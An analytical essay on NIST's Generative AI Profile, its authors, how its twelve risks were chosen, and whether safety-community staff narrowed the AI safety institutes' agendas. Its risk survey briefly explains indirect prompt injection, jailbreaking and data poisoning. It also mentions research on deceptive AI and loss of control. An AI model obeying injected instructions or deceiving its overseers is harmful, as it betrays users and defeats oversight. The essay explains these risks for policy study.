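# What NIST's Generative AI Profile shows about government AI priorities without safety-community staff

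## The Profile, the safety institutes and the argument that links them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. It is a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio and other content. The Profile lists twelve risks, from help with building weapons to leaks of personal data, and suggests what an organisation might do about them. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) puts the number of suggested actions at more than 200.

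Some people also cite the Profile in a dispute about the AI safety community's influence on government. That community consists of the research groups, companies and funders concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. They read the Profile as a record of what government measurement specialists cared about when they worked without recruits from the community. They compare it with the work of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that the United States, Britain and other countries set up from 2023 on to test advanced AI models. They argue that the institutes took up a shorter list of dangers because they hired from the safety community.

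### NIST and its framework for AI risk

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901, when, according to NIST (2009), American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany and held back American industry. The agency still lists measurement science, the development of standards and traceability (the ability to link a measurement back to an accepted reference) among its core competencies. It writes guidance and runs tests but has no regulatory power over AI, so a company that ignores the Profile breaks no NIST rule. *NIST*, a reference entry by the engineering association IEEE, classes the agency as non-regulatory, meaning that it does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards.

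The Profile builds on NIST's more general *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a voluntary framework released in January 2023. Congress had directed NIST, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, to produce such a resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. It also says that a trustworthy AI system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control.

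The framework has four core functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants software to summarise patient records could apply them to that project.

- **Govern** covers the hospital's own house. It assigns responsibility for the software, trains staff, writes policies and settles how much risk it will bear.
- **Map** establishes the context. The hospital works out who will use the summaries, what they will use them for and whom an error could hurt. At the end of this work it should know enough for an initial decision on whether to go ahead.
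- **Measure** means testing. The hospital chooses metrics (how often a summary contains a false statement, say), tests the software before deployment and regularly afterwards, and documents the risks that it cannot measure.
- **Manage** is the response. The hospital puts the risks in order of priority and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also keeps a way to switch the software off if it misbehaves.

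Governing applies throughout the other three functions, and NIST expects users to go through the cycle repeatedly. The functions divide into categories and then into 72 subcategories, each a short statement of a desired outcome. For example, one is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias, and others cover security and resilience, and the environmental impact of training the model. NIST lets the hospital decide how much risk to tolerate, within the laws and professional rules that already bind it. The hospital may also pick only the subcategories that suit its needs and resources.

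A profile applies this general scheme to a particular purpose, technology or activity. NIST gives the examples of a hiring profile and a fair housing profile, each of which would set out what the functions require of an organisation that uses AI for that purpose. The Generative AI Profile is a cross-sectoral profile, a type that covers technologies or activities shared by many industries, such as large language models. Published in 2024 under the main title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, it describes the twelve risks and then lists suggested actions for governing, mapping, measuring and managing them.

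### From working group to final text

Work on the Profile began before any president ordered it. On 22 June 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, announced the Generative AI Public Working Group. NIST invited volunteers, including technical experts from the private and public sectors, to sign up by 9 July. Their initial task was to give input on a generative AI profile. NIST also wanted the group to support its testing and measurement work, and hoped the group would eventually look for ways to apply generative AI to problems in health and climate change.

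President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to develop a generative AI "companion resource" to the framework, one of several assignments to NIST in the same section. The project the volunteers had joined that summer now had a presidential mandate. NIST explains on its web page for this assignment, *Generative AI* (2023), that it produced a draft by combining the group's work with responses to a public request for information.

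The US AI Safety Institute dates from November 2023. According to the wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, it was announced at that month's AI Safety Summit, hosted by Britain. The government placed the institute inside NIST, which describes it in the Profile's opening pages as continuing the efforts started by the executive order. The working group had already existed for more than four months when the institute was announced.

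NIST released the draft Profile on 29 April 2024 and, as Digital Policy Alert records, took public comments until 2 June. It published the final version on 26 July, the last of the 270 days. On the same day, Miller reports, the safety institute, then about eight months old, issued a first draft of its own guidance on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models with potential for both benefit and harm. That draft covered deliberate harm to individuals, public safety and national security. The same agency had therefore published a broad catalogue that included environmental damage and intellectual property, and a draft on misuse alone. Contrasts like this give the argument about staff much of its intuitive appeal.

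The two texts also came from different parts of the agency. The Profile's contact address is at the AI Innovation Lab in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, a long-standing research division. In a March 2026 slide presentation, NIST (2026) still showed the AI Innovation Lab and the institute as two separate AI programmes.

Both have outlasted the order. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, and the White House then ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "super intelligence". The institute's web page now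 has a new name as its heading, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's landing page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name in the version of 30 September 2026.

### What a baseline is

A baseline is a case without the factor under study, which an investigator uses to estimate what would have happened without it. The Profile uses this idea in a footnote on bias, where NIST points out that calling something harmful presumes a baseline that it makes worse. NIST chooses examples in which a person ends up worse off than they would have been with no AI system.

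Suppose a town council puts a speed camera on one road but not on a similar one. Over the next year, the police count 12 crashes on the road with the camera and 20 on the other. If the second road shows what would have happened on the first without the camera, the camera prevented eight crashes.

That inference can fail when the baseline was also exposed to the factor. Many drivers use both roads, and because of the camera they may have got into the habit of slowing down on both. Perhaps each road would have had 24 crashes without the camera. In that case the camera prevented 12 crashes on its own road, and the comparison's figure of eight understates its effect.

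The roads may also differ in some other way. If the second road has a blind junction that causes five crashes a year, the council has wrongly credited the camera with preventing five crashes, and the camera's real effect is three. If the junction were on the road with the camera instead, it would hide part of the camera's benefit. The police might also have logged every dented bumper on one road and only injuries on the other, in which case the two totals do not measure the same thing.

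The argument compares the priorities of the institutes, which have staff from the safety community, with those of the Profile, which was written without such staff. Priorities are hard to count, and the comparison could mislead in two ways. People from the safety community could have shaped the Profile without working at NIST, for instance through the working group or the public comments. The priorities might also differ for reasons unrelated to staff, since the Profile gives guidance to every organisation that uses generative AI, while the institutes test a small number of advanced models. Other possible reasons include instructions from the president, the intended readers and access to classified information.

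### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. NIST wrote the Profile without safety-community staff.
2. The Profile reveals how its writers ranked the risks of generative AI.
3. The safety institutes, which had safety-community staff, chose narrower agendas.
4. Those staff explain the difference.

The word "without" in premise 1 could mean that nobody who wrote the Profile came from the safety community or, more strongly, that the community had no appreciable influence on the text by any route. A list of authors is enough to check the weaker claim, but the Profile is a clean baseline only if the stronger one is true. If the stronger claim were false, that would not necessarily count against the safety community's importance. If outsiders from that community had persuaded NIST to include a risk it would otherwise have left out, the gap between the Profile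 and the institutes' agendas would be smaller than the community's real effect, just as the careful drivers hid part of the camera's effect.

Premise 2 treats the Profile as evidence of what its writers thought important. This requires some sign of priority in the text, which might be the order of the risks or the number of suggested actions NIST attached to each. That sign must also reflect the writers' own judgement, and not merely what they were asked to cover or found easy to turn into advice.

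Premise 3 assumes that the institutes "chose" their agendas. An institute's agenda may be narrow because its staff picked it or because a minister assigned it, and it shows what the staff wanted only if they picked it. The word "narrower" also requires a common scale. The Profile's twelve risks can provide one if a line in a guidance document and a programme of laboratory tests are comparable expressions of concern.

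Premise 4 is the causal claim, and it does not follow from the other three. Even if NIST wrote the Profile with no help from the safety community, the text shows a clear ranking, and the institutes freely chose a shorter list, something other than the staff could explain the gap. Premise 4 requires that the same institutes, with the same instructions and resources but with career measurement staff in place of safety-community staff, would have chosen a range closer to the Profile's.

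The answer helps show how much the safety community has contributed to government testing of dangerous capabilities, which is now an established activity. According to NIST, the US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model before its release. By June 2026, the institute had announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after deployment, as CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

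If the argument is sound, these programmes depend heavily on who holds the jobs. A funder who helps specialists move from safety research into government could claim some of the credit, and an agency that replaced those specialists with career measurement staff should expect to spread its attention over a wider set of harms. If presidents and security officials would have demanded the tests anyway, different hiring would affect how well the institutes do the work more than which dangers they work on. If premise 4 is true, the safety community is responsible for what the institutes left out as well as for what they tested, which matters to people who think the institutes neglected discrimination or privacy.

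## Who wrote the Profile and who staffed the safety institutes

The Profile's cover lists no authors. NIST credits eight people on an inside page, describing them as staff and guest researchers, and cites the same eight as authors in its publication record: Chloe Autio, Reva Schwartz, Jesse Dunietz, Shomik Jain, Martin Stanley, Elham Tabassi, Patrick Hall and Kamie Roberts. Premise 1, that NIST wrote the Profile without safety-community staff, depends first on who these people were.

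### The eight authors

The acknowledgement does not distinguish NIST employees from other contributors. About six weeks before publication, Tabassi (2024), then chief AI adviser, listed a NIST project team led by Schwartz in her presentation *AI Innovation Lab*. Her slide marks some members as federal employees and labels the others differently. It lists Hall as an associate, NIST's term for someone who works with the agency but is not its employee. It labels Jain "pathway", which Tabassi also used for a student on another team.

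NIST's current directory, *AI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division Staff*, lists Autio as a contractor and Dunietz as a federal employee who leads the AI Standards and Guidelines Group. Both may have held different positions in 2024. NIST's draft credits only the other seven authors, so Dunietz probably joined the project between April and July 2024.

If Autio was already a contractor, at most five of the eight were career NIST employees: Dunietz, Roberts, Schwartz, Stanley and Tabassi. The number may be lower, because the wording of the acknowledgement doesn't rule out that Roberts or Stanley was a guest. The Profile was therefore not the work of career measurement staff alone.

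The outsiders do not appear to come from the safety community, though. Hall and Atherton (2024) published a collection of risk management materials for generative AI, aligned with the draft. They refer readers to a Federal Reserve supervisory letter as well as NIST's framework, and they direct commercial users to Hall's firm, Hall Research. They also say the collection still lacks a method for estimating monetary losses from test results. These are concerns typical of a company's risk department. The Profile's references also include *Algorithmic Pluralism*, a 2023 paper on equal opportunity whose first author, S. Jain, is presumably the Jain who worked on the Profile. Neither work is about catastrophic risk.

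Tabassi is harder to classify because she also held a post at the safety institute. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce in April 2024, lists her as the institute's chief technology officer, an appointment the department had announced in February. NIST released the draft that month and listed her as an author. By 11 June she was presenting the AI Innovation Lab's work, while Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, presented separately on the institute.

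The two teams overlapped at a senior level while NIST was writing the Profile. Tabassi could equally have brought the institute's concerns into the text or NIST's habits into the institute. Her double role is better evidence that NIST people helped lead the institute than that the safety community contributed to the Profile.

### The working group and the list of risks

The eight authors may not have chosen the twelve risks. In an appendix, NIST thanks nine leads of the Generative AI Public Working Group: George Awad, Luca Belli, Harold Booth, Mat Heyman, Yooyoung Lee, Mark Przybocki, Schwartz, Stanley and Kyra Yee. The draft named six of them, and the final version added Booth, Przybocki and Stanley. Tabassi identified Awad and Yee as federal employees, and Lee and Schwartz as leaders of NIST teams. NIST's description of the nine covers both "the community and NIST staff", so it doesn't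 show whether the others were employees or volunteers.

Volunteers joined by filling in a NIST form, so people from safety organisations could have signed up as easily as people from software companies. Neither version of the Profile lists the members or gives their number.

*Risk Management & AI Governance*, by a Virginia consultant named McDonald, gives a public account of an early step. McDonald says NIST sent the members a short Concept Note with its "initial perspective" on a profile and invited them to challenge it. The note included a table of seven outcomes from the framework's govern function, with blank columns beside each for background, suggested actions and documentation. McDonald drafted his own entries, largely from his experience of contracts. On retiring an AI system, for example, he recalled that a government contractor often has to explain how it would hand the work over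 to a successor, and he recommended reviewing the data the old system had generated.

NIST had therefore fixed much of the structure before the volunteers responded. Its note also warned that generative AI systems had shown capabilities they were not trained for and might behave in unpredicted ways. People in the safety community often make this point, but here NIST made it to the volunteers.

The draft comes closest to explaining where the list of risks came from. NIST presented the twelve risks as ones it had defined, then added that they "were likewise identified by the GAI PWG" (the working group). "Likewise" could mean that the volunteers arrived at the same list independently, or that they approved a list NIST showed them.

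NIST dropped the sentence from the final version and no longer called the group "consensus-driven". It said instead that the group had limited its focus to governance, content provenance (records of where content came from and how it was altered), testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. These are ways of managing risks rather than risks themselves, so on this account the volunteers had more influence over the suggested actions than over the choice of risks. NIST gave no reason for the deletion. By July it had renamed and redefined several of the risks, so the old sentence might no longer have been accurate.

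The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) asked NIST to set out the main risks unique to generative AI in its response to NIST's request for information on the executive order. The fullest comment on the draft Profile from a body close to the safety community came from Oxford.

### What a safety organisation asked for

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research organisation founded at the University of Oxford in 2018 and independent since 2021. Its mission is to help humanity manage the transition to a world with advanced AI, and several of its researchers specialise in frontier systems, the most capable current models. In May 2024, six GovAI researchers sent NIST detailed suggestions in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024). They wrote in their own names and did not present the comments as GovAI's official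 position. They believed the draft's list of risks came from consultation with many members of the working group.

They thought that the draft covered most of the relevant ground but suggested six additions:

- **Labour automation**, with the physical, mental and social harms that go with losing a job.
- **Persuasion and deception**, including false beliefs, fraud and manipulation that leads to a loss of control over AI systems.
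- **Accidents** that follow from unintended behaviour by a model, as opposed to misuse.
- **Collective failure**, when the same fault appears everywhere at once. If many employers hire with the help of one biased model, the group it is biased against loses out with all of them.
- **Loss of control**, meaning that people can no longer meaningfully direct highly autonomous systems, which might then pursue goals at odds with human intentions.
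- **Election interference** through deepfakes and other synthetic content.

Loss of control and deception by AI systems are signature concerns of the safety community, while jobs, elections and discrimination in hiring are not. When these six had the chance to influence a general guide, they asked for a longer and broader one, contrary to the assumption in the argument about staff that people from the safety community prefer a short list of dangers.

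Murray and colleagues' advice on actions was less surprising. They wanted developers to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development and deployment. They also proposed a safety policy for catastrophic risks that would commit developers to evaluate models and to stop if safeguards fell short. They noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, and that another 13 companies had recently promised to write them. Other proposals came from ordinary corporate risk management, including a board committee, a chief risk officer and a register of known risks. They also complained that NIST's "foundational" label still covered several hundred actions, and asked NIST to mark a smaller core.

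None of the six proposed risks became a heading in the final Profile, which still has twelve, but the comment may have influenced the references. The GovAI researchers had recommended several works on deception, including a survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues (2024) and a technical report by Scheurer and colleagues (2023) on models that deceive their users under pressure. NIST added both to the reference list after the draft, though it could also have taken them from another comment or found them itself.

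Other changes went the opposite way. The GovAI researchers had also recommended *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a paper on deceptive behaviour that persists through safety training, but NIST removed the draft's citation of it. NIST also deleted misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems from its definition of Human-AI Configuration, the risk that covers poor interactions between people and machines. These deletions suggest that safety organisations had limited influence over the changes made between April and July.

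GovAI may also have had a chance to influence the Profile through its membership of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST established to bring together AI developers and users, researchers and civil society organisations. NIST announced the members in February 2024, and by June there were more than 280. According to Tabassi, one of the consortium's working groups dealt with risk management for generative AI, the subject of the Profile. However, NIST does not mention the consortium among the Profile's contributors, and having access to NIST staff as a member is very different from writing the document.

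### The studies behind the passage on weapons

Safety researchers could also influence the Profile through what its authors read. The clearest place to look is the passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where NIST relies on four pieces of outside research:

- *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Soice and colleagues, supports the point that language models could help people without scientific training to analyse and combine public information about biological and chemical threats.
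- Sandbrink (2023) compares language models with biological design tools. NIST uses the comparison to warn that these tools, specialised AI systems trained on scientific data, may add design capabilities that text-based models lack.
- *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, deals with the planning of attacks.
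- OpenAI's work on an early warning system (2024) deals with the use of language models to create biological threats.

NIST summarizes the RAND and OpenAI results together, saying that the models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. It infers that the best language models of the time did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack. It adds that making and using a biological or chemical agent would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure. This conclusion does not account for later models or later evidence on biological risk.

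In the draft, NIST relied only on RAND for the comparison with search engines. It also cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which red teamers (testers who try to draw harmful output from a model) had obtained general information on unconventional weapons, vulnerable targets and companies that could build a weapon. By July, NIST had removed that example and added OpenAI's early warning study, making the passage more reassuring.

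Some of this research came from organisations with ties to the safety community. VentureBeat, a technology news site, has described RAND as "tied to tech billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to find ways to benefit others as much as possible, and many of its members worry about catastrophe from AI. OpenAI develops AI models and has a commercial interest in how dangerous they appear. NIST had no comparable results of its own to cite in the passage, so it relied on others for both the concern about biological weapons and the evidence that tempered it.

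That dependence does not mean that the safety community put weapons on the list, because the executive order had given NIST tasks concerning CBRN materials, and that would have been reason enough to include them. The studies' effect on what NIST wrote under the heading is clearer than their effect on its decision to include the heading. The same caution applies to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing models for severe dangers, which NIST cites in both versions.

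In a footnote to the final text, NIST suggests that organisations could sort the twelve risks into technical failures, misuse by humans and harms to society. It attributes this grouping partly to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the British government published in 2024 and which the GovAI researchers had recommended as reading on loss of control. But NIST already had the three groups in April, when it asked readers of the draft whether to sort the risks this way. In July it kept its own names for the groups and added "malfunction", "malicious use" and "systemic risks" in brackets as alternatives. It borrowed some vocabulary and a reference but did not take up loss of control.

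### The people who joined the US institute

This report's argument depends on a difference between the people who wrote the Profile and the staff of the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced five additions to the institute's leadership, and only one of them, Paul Christiano, had made his career in AI safety research.

Christiano became head of AI safety. Before that, he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models act as people intend. There he pioneered work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and launched a project to test advanced models independently of their developers. That project now belongs to Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR).

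The other four had different backgrounds:

- **Adam Russell**, chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who directed the AI division of an institute at the University of Southern California. He had spent more than a decade in government, managing research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies.
- **Mara Quintero Campbell**, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, was a lawyer who had helped to run the Economic Development Administration, another part of the Commerce Department.
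- **Rob Reich**, senior adviser, was a political scientist at Stanford University who had written on ethics and technology. His task was to lead the institute's contacts with civil society.
- **Mark Latonero**, head of international engagement, came from the White House office that coordinated federal AI policy. Before that he had worked at NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework.

Including Kelly and Tabassi, the institute's leadership had seven members. Two of them, Tabassi and Latonero, had worked on AI at NIST, so NIST was better represented than the safety community. In slides that accompanied Tabassi's, Kelly described the institute's staff as talent from frontier laboratories, universities and government.

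The number of safety-community staff may be the wrong measure of their influence, however, because one specialist in the right post can decide what a laboratory measures. Christiano's job was to design and conduct the tests of frontier models, while Campbell ran operations and Latonero dealt with foreign governments. But when the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment, it had already given his post a focus on "capabilities of national security concern". His expertise fitted that focus, and the announcement doesn't show how much of it was his idea.

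The British government also drew on people from these circles. Two of the GovAI researchers who commented on the draft had worked with it, Jonas Schuett as an adviser on AI regulation and Markus Anderljung on secondment to the Cabinet Office. Neither post was at the British safety institute, so safety researchers could reach governments without joining a safety institute.

### The reported revolt over Christiano

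In March 2024, before the Commerce Department confirmed Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST employees and scientists were threatening to resign over it. According to the article, they feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism (a view that prioritizes the long-term future of humanity) would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that the agency had rushed him through the hiring process and told nobody until that day. The appointment reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Raimondo.

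If the story is right, NIST's scientists saw the safety community as outsiders with their own priorities, which supports the argument about staff. But the evidence is thin. VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge", all anonymous, and did not say whether any of them worked at NIST. It also did not say how many employees had threatened to leave, so the report could describe two unhappy people or opposition across the agency. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not responded by the time the article appeared.

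Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the one expert VentureBeat quoted by name, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the CBRN work that the executive order had assigned to NIST and the institute. But he also sympathised with NIST scientists who were uneasy about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks", since the agency's strength was methodical and well-grounded measurement. He thought it would be a shame if an appointment drove its best scientists away. On social media he added that quick hiring deserved praise because the order's deadlines required it.

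Kaushik's remarks suggest a disagreement about method, and those of the anonymous sources suggest one about objectivity. Neither objection was that the institute should test for bias or privacy instead of weapons, although VentureBeat did paraphrase critics of effective altruism who complained that the movement's focus led it to neglect such present-day harms. The article is reasonable evidence that some people around NIST distrusted Christiano's connections, but it gives little information about how many did and does not connect any of them with the Profile.

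### How independent the Profile was

The weaker version of premise 1 mostly holds. None of the Profile's eight authors has a known background in the safety community, and the one who held a post at the safety institute also spoke for NIST's AI Innovation Lab. The stronger version, that the community had no appreciable influence by any route, is harder to defend. Safety researchers commented on the draft, and NIST drew on research from their circles for its account of biological weapons. But NIST rejected all six risks that the GovAI researchers wanted as separate headings, and removed some of its original language on deception and misalignment. This evidence suggests that the community had a small influence on the Profile.

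The claim that the Profile records what career measurement staff cared about is weaker, because at least two of its eight authors were not career employees and an open group of volunteers helped shape the text. A safety institute staffed entirely by career NIST scientists might also have had different priorities from the Profile's.

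## The twelve risks and how the text changed between draft and final

In the argument about staff, the Profile's twelve risks are the standard for comparison, so an institute that works on only two of them looks narrow. But the risks differ in kind, because NIST named each one after an outcome, an object or a source. Harmful bias is a bad outcome, data privacy is something that needs protection, and the value chain is where problems can start.

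### Misuse by people

CBRN Information or Capabilities is the risk that generative AI will make it easier to design chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to find or combine dangerous information about them. NIST's example is an untrained person who uses a language model to analyse public threat information. How much this matters depends on what holds attackers back now, since a chatbot could help someone who lacks information but would do much less for someone who has the information but no laboratory.

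Information Security covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. Attackers could use AI to find weaknesses in software, write malware or compose phishing messages. NIST cites reports that language models can already discover some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. An attack on an AI system can take the form of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, and the system then follows them. Security researchers have shown that an attacker could use this method to steal proprietary data or run malicious code remotely. Attackers can also tamper with a model's training data, which is known as data poisoning.

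Information Integrity covers misinformation, which people spread without meaning to deceive, and disinformation, which they spread to deceive. NIST took its definition from a 2022 White House research roadmap, which describes trustworthy information as accurate, traceable to its source and open about uncertainty. NIST's best-known example is a synthetic image of a Pentagon explosion, which went viral and briefly pushed down the stock market. The risk can also arise without misuse, when a model invents a fact and starts a false story.

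Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content refers mainly to sexual images of children and to intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent. NIST notes that a generated image of child abuse can take investigators' time away from finding real victims, even when it shows no real child.

Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content includes threats, incitement, advice on self-harm or crime, and hateful or stereotyping speech. Users can get some of this material by jailbreaking a model, which means wording a request to get around its restrictions. Other cases involve no bad intent. For example, NIST cites studies in which people told chatbots about their mental health and reacted badly to unhelpful replies.

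### Faults in the model and in how people use it

Confabulation occurs when a system produces false content and presents it confidently. The term also covers answers that contradict earlier ones or depart from the material the user supplied. In NIST's medical example, a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. The system may also add invented citations or a plausible chain of reasoning, which give the reader more reason to trust the error. This can happen in response to an ordinary question, without anyone misusing the system.

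The Harmful Bias or Homogenization risk covers two problems. Bias includes stereotyped output and unequal performance. When users ask image generators for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges, the results show too few women, members of racial minorities and people with disabilities. A language model may also work less well in languages other than English or in certain dialects. NIST warns that if people assume the model works equally well for everyone, the groups it serves badly could end up worse off than with no AI at all.

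Homogenization means that outputs become too alike. Many products can use the same underlying model, so a fault in that model can affect all of them. A related problem, model collapse, occurs when developers train a model too heavily on AI-generated text or images, and less common material disappears from its output.

NIST uses "Human-AI Configuration" to mean a poor fit between a system and the people who use it. Users may trust the system too much, grow emotionally attached to it or treat it as human. They may also trust it too little, as when an expert who dislikes AI on principle doesn't use a tool that would have helped.

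### Data, property, suppliers and the environment

Data Privacy covers the leakage and unauthorised use or disclosure of personal information. Privacy problems can begin with training, since most developers don't disclose exactly where their data came from and people may not know that a model learned from theirs. Models sometimes memorise their training data, and attackers have got language models to reveal sensitive information from it. A model can also infer facts about someone by combining scattered sources, even if no single source contains them. NIST points out that a wrong inference can also harm the person, for instance if a company relies on it to make a decision about them.

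Intellectual Property covers the copying of copyrighted, trademarked or licensed material without permission, as well as plagiarism and the exposure of trade secrets. A model that repeats a memorised passage from a book could infringe copyright. That depends partly on how courts rule, because American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use". NIST therefore writes of "alleged" copyrighted content and says the legal debate is ongoing.

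It makes sense to include copyright in a guide for organisations, since they can be sued over it. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary of the Profile by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that companies could cite their use of the Profile's practices as a defence against claims of negligence, bias or infringement.

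Value Chain and Component Integration concerns the datasets, models and software that an organisation gets from others. If a supplier obtained data improperly or failed to check it, the organisation may not find out. NIST gives the example of widely used test datasets that contain labelling errors, which can distort the scores people use to choose between models. A long supply chain does harm indirectly, by making other harms more likely and their causes harder to trace.

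The Environmental Impacts risk covers the effects of the energy and other resources that AI consumes. NIST cites estimates that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between New York and San Francisco. These emissions occur even if the model never makes a mistake and nobody misuses it.

### Why the twelve do not fit one scale

NIST defines risk as a combination of likelihood and the size of the consequences, so in principle very different dangers can be measured on the same scale. A fault with a one-in-two chance of costing $10,000 and an attack with a one-in-10,000 chance of costing $50 million both have an expected cost of $5,000. This comparison requires a probability for each danger and a common unit of harm, and NIST had neither for most of the twelve risks.

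The more obvious difficulty is that the risks have different units. Carbon emissions are measured in tonnes, copyright damages in dollars and weapons attacks in deaths, while a humiliating fake photograph has no natural unit. Someone could convert them all into money, but the result would depend heavily on the prices chosen. Even a single risk may be hard to measure. NIST says there was no agreed method for estimating the environmental impacts of generative AI, and that the overall effect of confabulation was difficult to estimate because its consequences are so varied.

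The probabilities also differ in kind. A tester can ask a model a thousand questions and count the false answers. The chance of a biological attack depends on whether people try one and whether they change their plans if one route is blocked. Copyright risk also depends on a future legal ruling. For bias, NIST acknowledges that people can disagree about whether there is any harm to count when a system works well for one group and even better for another, because there is no obvious baseline for comparison.

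The twelve risks also overlap. Suppose a hospital buys summarising software that the supplier tested badly, and a doctor trusts and acts on a detail the software invented. That accident involves confabulation, Human-AI Configuration and the value chain, so adding up the harm under all three headings would count the same harm three times.

NIST had trouble sorting the risks into groups. A footnote divides them into technical failures, misuse and harms to society, but it lists Data Privacy under all three. It also lists Human-AI Configuration under misuse, although the final definition of that risk does not mention misuse. The draft's definition did, and the footnote calls another risk by its name from the April draft, so NIST may have worked out the groups before it finished revising the list.

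The number twelve is also somewhat arbitrary. NIST could have split Information Security into two risks, or combined the two headings on harmful content. In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order* put the number of risks in the draft at 13, although it lists 12. An agenda that covers two of the twelve headings therefore doesn't necessarily address one-sixth of the danger.

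### The overlap with a frontier-risk agenda

A frontier-risk agenda focuses on severe harms from the most capable models: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It covers CBRN and the offensive half of Information Security, or about one and a half of the Profile's twelve headings. The Profile has no heading for loss of control.

The defensive half of Information Security is a less clear case. Most of it is ordinary computer security, the kind a bank would want for its customer chatbot. But NIST also includes the confidentiality of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Someone who stole the weights of a highly capable model could run it without the developer's safeguards, so people who worry about frontier risks have their own reason to care about theft.

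The other ten risks fall mostly outside the safety community's focus. A confabulated legal citation or a biased picture of a judge can do real damage without a frontier model, and neither is likely to kill many people. There are partial exceptions. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* (2024) lists child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery, alongside biological weapons and offensive cyber operations, among the harms that the safety institute's draft guidance on misuse could help prevent. The institute's first guidance on misuse therefore covered at least part of a third risk in the Profile.

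The methods overlap more than the topics do. NIST describes jailbreaking under violent content but notes that it is also relevant to CBRN, privacy, information security and obscene content. A laboratory that tested only whether people could trick a model into helping with a weapon would also learn something about how well the model's other restrictions hold.

### What NIST changed after April

The most visible change was that the text got shorter. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than 400 suggested actions in the draft and credited input from a working group of more than 2,500 members. In July, NIST announced just over 200 in the final version. The number of actions in the tables for the govern function fell from 122 to 58.

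Much of the draft was repetitive, so this does not mean that NIST lost interest in half its subjects. The draft's govern tables had at least eight actions on acceptable uses of AI, covering illegal uses, decision-making, types of interface and so on, while the final tables have three. NIST also stopped marking some groups of actions as "foundational", its term for the minimum an organisation should do. Many of the draft's actions were not linked to any particular risk, but every action in the final govern tables is linked to at least one.

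NIST renamed four of the twelve risks. The largest change was to "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization", which became "Harmful Bias or Homogenization". The draft described toxicity as negative, disrespectful or unreasonable language, and put it first in both the heading and the discussion. NIST moved hateful and stereotyping speech to "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", which it renamed "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". The section on bias then dealt more directly with discrimination and unequal performance. NIST mostly reclassified toxicity rather than dropping it, although the word no longer appears in the risk titles.

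NIST also changed its explanation of confabulation. In April NIST wrote that confabulations were "not an inherent flaw of language models themselves" and attributed them to the early stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. In July NIST called them "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". Both versions trace the problem to statistical prediction, but the final one makes it sound harder for a developer to remove. That is less comforting to companies that sell these systems, because it implies that even a good model will give some false answers and that organisations should check for them.

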